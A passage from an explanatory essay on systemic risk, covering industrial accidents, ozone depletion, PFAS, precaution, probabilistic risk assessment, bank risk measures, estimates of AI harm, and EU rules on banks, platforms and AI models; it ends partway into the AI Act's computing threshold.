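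Since 1996, the Seveso rules have required national authorities to identify groups of sites where a major accident would be more likely or worse because the sites are close together. The companies must then exchange information and account for each other's hazards in their safety reports and emergency plans. Without such a rule, a company might not know what its neighbour stores. But the rule sets no minimum distance between sites, and exchanging information has limited effect in an old industrial district where the tanks already stand side by side.

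### Was Bhopal systemic?

The gas itself, rather than the failure of some other service, killed most of the people who died at Bhopal. The leak overwhelmed the hospitals, which must have caused more deaths, but even excellent hospitals could not have saved most of the people with the heaviest exposure. By the working test, Bhopal was therefore mainly a local catastrophe, like Chernobyl. If the plant's safeguards counted as the system that failed, almost any accident would be systemic; the same objection applies to thalidomide.

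The causes of the Bhopal disaster were more widespread than the harm. Other companies also stored dangerous chemicals near homes and saved money on maintenance. In August 1985, Union Carbide's West Virginia plant, which had higher standards than the Bhopal plant, leaked a different toxic chemical, and more than 100 people needed treatment. Bhopal can fairly be called a local catastrophe with systemic causes, if "systemic" means only that many plants shared the same weaknesses.

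Like the nuclear companies after Three Mile Island, chemical companies feared that one firm's accident would damage them all. Canadian producers started a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and American producers followed in 1988. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members had reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than similar companies outside the programme. The programme at the time had no outside inspections or real penalties, whereas nuclear operators faced both. Governments did more than the industry's programme; India, for example, passed an Environment Protection Act in 1986 and made environmental assessments compulsory for large projects in 1994, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*.

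### How a safe refrigerant damaged the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and poisoned people. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and colleagues proposed replacing them with CFCs, which do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs were safer than the gases they replaced, but no test of their effects on a person or a kitchen would have revealed that they deplete the ozone layer.

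The problem was that they last for decades, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ozone there absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted what would happen next:

1. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
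3. The chlorine monoxide, ClO, meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom is free again and returns to step 2.

A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but estimates of long-term ozone loss then fell, to between 2 and 4 per cent in a 1984 report by the US National Research Council.

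In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200 in a few years. (A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level.) A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software had marked such low readings as possible errors. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) wrote in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat "proved far worse than forecast".

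The models had left out stratospheric clouds, which form in the Antarctic winter because a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds back into active ones, and spring sunlight then sets off the ozone destruction. ClO becomes so abundant that pairs of molecules react with each other, which frees the chlorine without loose oxygen atoms. The reaction's rate depends on the square of the amount of ClO, so twice as much ClO destroys ozone about four times as fast. This helps explain why the hole appeared within a few years after chlorine had built up steadily for decades.

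### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. It initially required a cut of only half, but later amendments required a full phase-out. Every country has ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that ozone-depleting substances have been reduced by 99.5 per cent. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere simulated a world without controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

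Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

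The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the greatest loss of ozone in 2025 was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made the hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. The US agency NOAA (2026) quotes Newman as saying that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 peak.

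Two leaks have slowed the ozone layer's recovery, one of them of CFC-11. In 2018, scientists found from air measurements that somebody was releasing it again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. If they had continued at 67,000 tonnes a year, they would have delayed Antarctic recovery by well over a decade, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*.

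The other leak is legal because the treaty exempts substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators agreed to the exemption because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. At a leakage rate of 3.6 per cent, the ozone layer would recover in 2073 instead of 2066, according to MIT. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* puts the delay at between 6 and 11 years with the uncertainty included.

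### PFAS

PFAS are a family of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in pans, raincoats, firefighting foam, medical devices and computer chips. Industrial production began in the 1940s. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and more than 1,400 are in use, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), a report on the EU's approach to them.

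The same strong bonds make them break down extremely slowly. Suppose factories release 100 tonnes of a chemical a year for 50 years and then stop.

| | Half breaks down in 1 year | Half breaks down in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment after 50 years of releases | About 144 tonnes | About 4,900 tonnes |
| 50 years after the releases stop | Practically none | About 4,700 tonnes |

The amount of the short-lived chemical levels off within a few years, once it breaks down as fast as factories release it. The long-lived one keeps building up, so a release rate that looks harmless in the first year may cause harm by the fiftieth.

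PFAS also travel in water. Euronews (2026) reports that the EU's environment agency found them to be widespread in rivers and lakes, and that several EU commissioners and ministers who had their blood tested all had PFAS in it.

Evidence of harm came late. The manufacturer 3M was finding these chemicals in its workers' blood by the late 1970s, but the public learned little until 1999, when a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont. A related settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 people who had drunk contaminated water. By 2012, when one of the chemicals, PFOA, had been on the market for about 60 years, the scientists in charge had found probable links between it and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

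PFAS create a large externality because their costs fall mostly on people who never chose to use them. In 2019 the Nordic Council of Ministers put the health costs in the European Economic Area at €52 billion to €84 billion a year, though such totals depend heavily on uncertain estimates of how much illness PFAS cause. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

The EU has restricted PFAS a few at a time. Limits for food packaging took effect in August 2026 (Houba, *EU packaging regulation enters into force*, 2026). Five countries have proposed restricting the whole family instead. The risk committee of the EU's chemicals agency agrees that current rules do not control emissions well enough (ECHA, 2026). The agency's economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026 (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). Legislation should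 follow in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

### Does a systemic failure have to be sudden?

Slow damage from climate change and antibiotic resistance fitted the working test awkwardly because nothing obviously failed first.

Ozone loss passes the test. The function at risk is protection from ultraviolet light. CFCs from every country mix in the same atmosphere, so every region is exposed to the same chlorine. Some feedback also amplifies the loss, because air with less ozone absorbs less sunlight and stays colder, which helps the clouds last. Most of the harm would have fallen on people far from the fridges and spray cans that released the CFCs. The ozone layer would have failed just as completely if it had thinned evenly over a century, although the hole appeared quickly.

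PFAS pollution is a more borderline case of systemic risk. Whether the water system has failed depends on whether its function is to supply water or safe water. The taps still run, but many wells no longer provide safe water because of a common exposure. The European Court of Auditors found that most water suppliers meet the EU's limits, so the supply of safe water has largely survived, though at a cost. PFAS pollution is therefore systemic where people have lost safe water, and could become so more widely as it accumulates.

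A systemic failure can be gradual, but it is then harder to identify than a closed bank or a flooded generator. Someone has to decide how much loss counts as failure, which is partly a judgement about how much harm people should accept. For ozone, *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* uses a proposed limit of 276 Dobson units, 5 per cent below the pre-industrial level.

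### Irreversibility and regrettable substitution

Damage is irreversible in practice if it far outlasts the people it harms. The ozone layer will recover about 80 years after the treaty that saved it. Many PFAS will last longer, and filtering them out of drinking water does not remove them from rivers or soil. Engineers can learn from a plant accident and prevent the next one, but by the time anyone learns that a persistent chemical is harmful, much of what people will later be exposed to is already in the environment.

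Banning a chemical can also lead companies to replace it with a similar one that turns out to be harmful, which regulators call regrettable substitution. CFCs gave way to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then to HFCs, which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs and should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Some of the newest refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which is a PFAS under the widest definitions. Scientists disagree about whether it is harmful at present levels.

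PFOA has a similar history. DuPont replaced it with GenX, which scientists then found in a North Carolina river. In 2019 the EU listed GenX as a substance of very high concern.

This keeps happening because companies look for a replacement that does the same job, and the property needed for that job is often the one that causes the harm. A chemical that survives in a hot pan is also likely to survive in a river. Companies then check the replacement only for the harm already known. At ten a year, regulators would need 140 years to assess the 1,400 PFAS in use, which is the best argument for restricting them as a group. However, a group ban also covers PFAS that may be harmless.

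### The argument for precaution

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The argument behind this has four premises:

1. Some products may do serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Proof of that harm often comes only after many people have been exposed.
3. If regulators wait for proof, much of the harm will therefore be unavoidable by the time they act.
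4. A restriction is easier to undo than the harm, because regulators can lift it if the product proves safe.

So regulators should restrict such a product once there is credible evidence of danger, even without proof.

The history of PFAS supports the first three premises well, but the fourth is the weakest. Critics such as the law professor Cass Sunstein reply that delay also harms people, and that this harm can be just as permanent. For example, a ban on CFCs in 1930 would have kept poisonous refrigerants in people's kitchens. A precautionary rule that counted every possible harm would also forbid most regulation, because regulation can cause harm too.

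Supporters can answer that precaution can take account of the cost of delay, and that whether delay is worthwhile can depend on how long a chemical persists. Suppose a chemical is worth €1 billion a year and has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, each year's output does €200 million of damage for every year it stays in the environment. If it lasts five years, the expected damage from one year's output is €100 million, so it makes sense to keep using the chemical while scientists investigate. If it lasts 100 years, the expected damage is €2 billion, so it makes sense to hold off until they have finished.

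That reply is sound, but it makes precaution depend on a calculation whose inputs are open to argument. If future damage counts for 3 per cent less with each year of delay, the expected damage from the long-lived chemical drops to about €630 million, and using it looks worthwhile again. People who disagree about precaution often differ on how much weight to give future generations, or on whether a 10 per cent chance is realistic.

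In the dispute over PFAS, the European Environmental Bureau's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) invokes precaution and calls for few exemptions, all with strict time limits. The European Chemicals Agency's economic committee said in its draft opinion that a full ban with a short transition was unlikely to be proportionate because several uses have no good alternative, according to EcoMundo's *PFAS restriction under REACH*. The European Commission wants to ban PFAS in consumer goods and exempt only essential uses that lack alternatives, Agence Europe's *European Commission preparing stricter framework for forever chemicals or PFAS* reports. This compromise is sensible because a stain-resistant sofa and a heart valve should not face the same rule, but officials would still have to decide which uses are essential.

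### "No data, no market"

Before 2007, companies in the EU could keep selling about 100,000 older chemicals without testing them. The authorities had to show that a chemical was dangerous, and they had chosen only 141 for priority assessment. The REACH regulation shifted this burden to companies. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year may not sell it without registering it and providing safety data.

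Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the final deadline for older chemicals, in 2018. These registrations form one of the largest collections of chemical safety data in the world, and companies paid for most of it. The authorities have since used such data to list about 250 substances of very high concern.

But regulators do not have to approve a chemical before it is registered, as they must approve a drug before it is sold. In 2018 German authorities found that about a third of the files on the highest-volume chemicals lacked required data, and those chemicals had stayed on the market. REACH also exempts polymers from registration, which leaves out many PFAS. Even when the data are good, a chemical is not restricted until officials act on them. According to EEB's *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice*, a review by campaign groups found nearly two-thirds of 22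 planned restriction files effectively frozen. Enforcement is also patchy. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks on the PFAS restrictions in chemicals law.

### Why CFCs were easier to phase out

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so negotiators had few firms to deal with. The largest firms also expected to earn money from the replacements. The harm was easy to explain and to see on a satellite map. Rich countries, which used most of the CFCs, had many fair-skinned people at risk of skin cancer, so they stood to gain from their own cuts.

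The treaty's design also helped. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and it set up a fund to help developing countries switch. In November 2026 governments agreed that the fund would have $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million of new money.

Phasing out CFCs did not look easy beforehand. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Good substitutes for many uses came only after the Montreal Protocol had created a market for them, so a lack of alternatives today is a weak reason never to set a deadline.

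PFAS lack most of these advantages. They include many more substances and have many more uses, their health effects are spread across many common diseases, and satellites cannot photograph them. The EU's economic committee supports exemptions where evidence shows that alternatives are lacking, according to SpecChemOnline's *ECHA committees support PFAS restriction*, so officials have to debate uses such as raincoats, heat pumps and microchips separately.

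## How systemic risk is measured, and how well the measures have worked

A decision to restrict a persistent chemical can depend on an estimate of whether a 10 per cent chance of harm is realistic. Engineers estimate how often a plant will fail by adding up the ways it could. Financial economists use share prices to estimate how short of capital banks would be in a crisis. Planners also use simulations and scenarios, especially where data are scarce. These methods have been good at finding particular weaknesses but much worse at estimating the probability of a disaster.

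### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what would follow. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first comprehensive PRA for nuclear plants, used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failed safeguard and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could explain it. Engineers have data on pumps and valves, so they can estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it has never failed before.

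Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. Both its generators then fail 1 time in 900, as in the earlier example with shared causes, and the crew fails to restore power in time 1 time in 10. The chance of a meltdown by this route is 1/20 × 1/900 × 1/10, or 1 in 180,000 a year. An analyst who wrongly treated the generators as independent would get 1 in 2 million. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) illustrates the same mistake with the 13 generators at Fukushima. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing independently in a given year, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

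The 1975 Reactor Safety Study added up the probabilities of the different routes to a meltdown and estimated the total chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people three years. The study's summary estimated that 100 reactors had a one in a million chance per year of causing an accident with at least 1,000 deaths, about the same as the chance of a meteor hitting an American population centre.

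Critics attacked these figures, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the figures were too high or too low. The original study had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which probably made it too optimistic, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising, as staff did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The study put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues were sure the real uncertainty was larger but could not say by how much. They added that any such estimate may leave out some accidents, because nobody can list them all.

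In January 1979 the NRC (1979) announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall figure as reliable, though it still supported using the method to compare designs. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian, recounts how the accident revived interest in PRA, because the 1975 study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. The 1975 study had also traced much of the risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem, which engineers then dealt with. Its list of likely routes to an accident was therefore useful even though its overall figure was in doubt.

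### Checking the estimates against accidents

The NRC's goal for these estimates is no more than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the roughly 440 reactors that the IAEA listed in January 2026 (415 in operation and 23 in suspended operation) would have one event about every 23 years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened within 32 years, when there were often fewer reactors than now. The same rate implies about two events over the 20,551 reactor-years that the world's reactors have run in total.

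The IAEA publishes no comprehensive list of reactor accidents, so researchers make their own, and their counts differ. Raju counts eight damaged reactors, including two at Saint-Laurent in France, in one of which only 50 kilograms of fuel melted. The NRC has compared several other counts, including ones by Kaiser and Cochran.

| What counts as an event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
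| The three best-known accidents, with Fukushima as one (Kaiser) | 3 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Significant fuel melting at commercial reactors, with Fukushima as one (Raju) | 6 | 1 in 2,541 |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor separate (Raju) | 8 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Any damaged reactor that had ever supplied the grid, including experimental ones (Cochran) | 11 | About 1 in 1,300 |

The conclusion depends on these choices. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and events were independent, the chance of three or more by now would be about a third, so the famous accidents alone are no evidence against that rate. The chance of six or more would be about 2 per cent, and of eight or more about 0.1 per cent. But one tsunami damaged three reactors at Fukushima, so those three events were not independent. Raju counts them separately because each reactor also contributed its own years of operation. That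 is reasonable for estimating the risk from a particular reactor, but an estimate of how often the world will face a nuclear disaster should count Fukushima once.

The NRC rejects all such averages as a basis for regulation because they treat all reactors as alike. A Soviet RBMK and a modern American plant have different designs, and owners have changed many plants since 1979. The objection is fair, but it depends on those changes having made plants safer. Rose and Sweeting (2016), who estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no evidence that the industry had learned from accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. With so few accidents, they could easily have missed a real improvement.

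The American record alone doesn't show whether the 1975 estimate was accurate either. The United States has had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, from which the NRC calculates that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 reactor-years. The 1975 estimate falls inside that range. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry reply to the Lewis review, argued that the study was too optimistic by a factor of less than four at most, and that worst case also falls inside the range.

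For new designs, PRA gives figures between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25 million. Raju argues that the accident record rules out such low figures. The record can't do so directly, since the accidents all happened in older designs, but it does show that the industry has had more accidents than we would expect if such figures applied to reactors in general. The NRC itself has advised caution about any figure below 1 in 100,000, which includes all of these, because of the remaining uncertainties in the method.

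### Measuring a bank's contribution to a crisis

Banks have long used "value at risk", the loss they expect not to exceed on, say, 95 days out of 100. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier extended the idea to the whole financial system. Their measure, CoVaR, is the system's value at risk when a particular bank is in distress. If the system's value at risk is $100 billion when the bank is in its normal state and $130 billion when the bank is in distress, the bank's contribution is $30 billion. But CoVaR doesn't show whether the increase comes from contagion or common exposure.

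SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, proposed, estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the market. If D is the bank's debt, W the market value of its equity, k the share of its assets that it must hold as capital and f the fraction of its equity that it would lose, then

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − f)W

A bank with debt of 900 and equity of 100 has assets of 1,000. If its capital requirement is 8 per cent, it needs capital of 80, so it looks safe. If a crisis halves its equity to 50, its assets fall to 950 and it needs capital of 76, which leaves a shortfall of 26. The formula gives the same result: (0.08 × 900) − (0.92 × 50) = 72 − 46 = 26.

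New York University's V-Lab publishes SRISK for many firms, assuming a 40 per cent fall in the market over six months. SRISK needs only public data, so anyone can follow it between regulators' annual tests. But the Federal Reserve (2020) objects that it counts a bank's surplus capital as a negative shortfall. Suppose a bank would be short by 40 in half of all severe crises and have 20 to spare in the other half. SRISK averages these to 10, but a government covering the shortfalls would pay 20 on average, because it could not collect the surplus.

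Brownlees and Engle report that SRISK ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to risk as early as the first quarter of 2005. But they designed the measure after the crisis, so a better test is "out of sample", on events they did not use to design it. Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues assembled data on New York banks before 1933 for such a test in *Back to the future* (2020), and their 2018 working paper lists eight panics from before federal deposit insurance. CoVaR and SRISK both helped to identify systemically important banks up to six months before a panic, beyond what ordinary risk measures showed, but were "only somewhat effective" at predicting the panics themselves.

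A regulator can use these measures to decide which banks to examine first, but should not treat a low total as a sign that the system is safe. Like other measures based on market prices, they can also be low when the system is most fragile.

### What stress tests missed

A stress test calculates whether each bank would still have enough capital after an imagined shock, such as a deep recession. Regulators can use confidential information about loans, unlike outsiders who work from share prices. How useful the result is still depends on whether they choose the right shock.

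Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, had to pass a stress test every quarter. They were still passing a few months before the government took control of them in September 2008. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had not updated the test's model as mortgage lending changed, and that the model assumed too mild a path for house prices. Iceland's stress tests failed for a different reason. In August 2008, IMF staff wrote that the tests suggested the country's banking system was resilient. Its three largest banks collapsed in October, when they could no longer renew their foreign borrowing.

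Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024, a year after it failed. The test might not have helped, because interest rates fell in the severe scenario for 2022, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The danger to the bank was a rise in rates followed by a run, and the scenario included neither.

Stress tests have worked better as part of a rescue. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks, published each bank's results and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors became more willing to fund the banks, partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any that could not raise it privately, which made the results easier to trust.

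### What simulations and scenarios can show

A simulation applies a set of rules to many simulated people, banks or machines. It can show that a mechanism could produce a disaster, and which changes would help if the rules are right. It can't give the disaster's probability unless somebody already knows the probabilities the simulation needs as inputs.

In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. People did change their behaviour, so the actual death toll could not test the estimate. The model was useful for comparing policies, but the comparisons relied on guesses about how far people would comply.

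Organisations use scenarios to work out what they would do if a particular event happened. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that hospitals and social care would not cope. The weakness was real, but the official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had concentrated on influenza and thought too little about how to stop a new virus from spreading.

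Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only a 26 per cent chance of happening. But that doesn't make the disaster itself unlikely, because it might happen in many other ways. Planners should judge a scenario much more by whether it reveals a weakness that also matters in other scenarios than by how probable its exact sequence is.

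### Why linked rare failures are so hard to measure

The shortage of cases is easiest to express mathematically. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and n trials have passed without it. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the record. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is about e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

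p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The *Reactor Safety Study* noted that reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. The rule implies that a reactor's chance of a meltdown could still have been as high as 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, a year, which is 300 times the study's estimate. The record was compatible with the estimate but gave it almost no support.

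The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and linked failures break that assumption. If 1,000 banks go ten years without a failure, they provide 10,000 bank-years, and the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 a year. But if the banks would fail only in a national property crash, the evidence is just ten years without a crash, and the extra banks add no information about how likely a crash is. The upper limit is then about 26 per cent a year. The rule gives 30 per cent because it is less accurate for small n.

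The rule also assumes that nothing changes between trials. Data on American mortgages from the 1990s understated the risk of those from 2006, because lenders had relaxed their standards. When safety improves, old data overstate the risk, which is why the NRC objects to including Chernobyl in an average for American plants. An analyst can drop the old data, but that leaves even fewer cases.

Some links are also hard to see until something fails. Examples include the electrical panels that flooded at Fukushima and the similarities depositors saw between Silicon Valley Bank and other banks.

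Finally, people change their behavior in response to measures. The rules of the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were public, so the companies knew exactly how much capital they needed to pass and had little reason to hold more. A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts, which makes it look like a false alarm.

### Putting numbers on harm from AI

All four difficulties apply to AI, and developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors. Researchers have nevertheless begun to publish estimates, mainly by breaking an attack into steps, asking experts about a specific event, or asking people for their overall judgement.

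The approach closest to PRA came from SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, in December 2025. Its researchers built nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts, and AI models instructed to act as experts, used AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combined these estimates into a range. The estimates suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective. But engineers know from experience how often a pump fails, while estimating the chance of a successful attack from a test score is mostly judgement. The simulated experts may not add much independent evidence, since they are copies of a few AI models with similar training.

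In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell to about 0.4 per cent if safeguards were added. Most of those surveyed did not expect any model to reach that level before 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 already had by April 2025.

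They were therefore wrong about the speed of progress, but nobody can yet check their estimate of the danger. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1.5 per cent annual chance of such an epidemic would take about 200 years without one, even if conditions stayed the same.

Judgements about the largest harms vary much more. In a forecasting tournament that the same institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38 per cent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that things had a 25 per cent chance of going "really, really badly", a less specific outcome than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a book that month that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with current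 methods. These estimates differ partly because the questions differed, but the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question and their medians still differed by a factor of about eight.

The institute checked the tournament's shorter-term predictions in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions, people whose short-term predictions were more accurate did not have noticeably different views about long-term catastrophe, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

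Hacker and colleagues report a complaint that European AI law lacks the precise measures of systemic risk that finance has. Finance has more exact formulas, but even with decades of prices and balance sheets, they did not give reliable warning of crises, so AI regulators would gain less by copying them than the complaint implies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* instead maps the steps from an AI capability to a harm and uses them to look for places to intervene. This map is much like an event tree without the probabilities. It can't show a government how much to spend, but it can help a developer find a missing safeguard, as the 1975 study did for reactors.

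## How laws decide what is systemic: banks, platforms and AI models

Legislators cannot wait for a reliable measure of systemic risk, so they attach duties to something they can observe. Bank regulators look at a bank's place in the financial system. The EU counts an online platform's users and judges an AI model by what it can do, using the amount of computation used in training as a first indication.

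### Banks: a score for importance

The Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, scores the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories:

- size
- interconnectedness, or what a bank owes other financial firms and what they owe it
- substitutability, or how far customers rely on it for services such as payments
- complexity, including derivatives and assets that are hard to value
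- cross-border activity

A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for all the banks in the sample. If a bank has 3 per cent of the total for size, 4 for interconnectedness, 2 for substitutability, 5 for complexity and 1 for cross-border activity, its average is 3 per cent, or 300 basis points. Banks with at least 130 points count as globally important and must hold extra shareholders' equity, starting at 1 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. The bank in this example would have to hold an extra 1.5 per cent. About 30 banks qualify.

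The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Credit Suisse was on the list and reported a healthy capital ratio at the end of 2022. Its customers withdrew their money anyway, and the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS in March 2023.

Because each bank's score is based on its share of the total, scores also don't reflect changes that affect all banks equally. If all the banks doubled their lending to one another, no score would change, even though a chain of defaults would become more dangerous. Banks can also lower their scores temporarily. Economists at the BIS found in 2021 that European banks shrank some of the business that counts toward their scores just before the year-end date when regulators measured it.

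### Platforms: a count of users

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act lists four groups of these risks but does not define the term. Hacker and colleagues summarise the groups as illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health and children, along with gender-based violence. Companies must consider how their recommendation systems might spread such harm.

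Critics of the law object that an open-ended list lets political pressure and bargaining with the platforms decide what it means. They also ask whether the system at risk is the whole platform, its recommendation software or the wider internet. Renn and colleagues made the same complaint about discussions of systemic risk in general.

The list lets officials act on harm from AI without first determining how advanced the model is. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X over its AI tool Grok after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

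### The AI Act's definition

The definition in point 65 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* has three parts:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the "Union market", the EU's single market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
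3. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

The third part comes closest to the idea of linked failures. If a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency all use products built on one model, they have a common exposure, because a fault in the model could affect all three.

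The second part is harder to interpret. If "market" means only commerce, harm to dignity or public debate might not count. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading that includes fundamental rights among the rules that make up the EU's market. They would rather delete the condition altogether, and point out that the Digital Services Act has no such condition even though it is based on the same article of the EU treaties. The choice makes little difference in some cases, such as biased recruitment software, which violates people's rights and also stops employers from hiring the best candidates.

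### The computing threshold

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, tests can show that a model has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication).

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for the main stage of training at

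C ≈ 6ND

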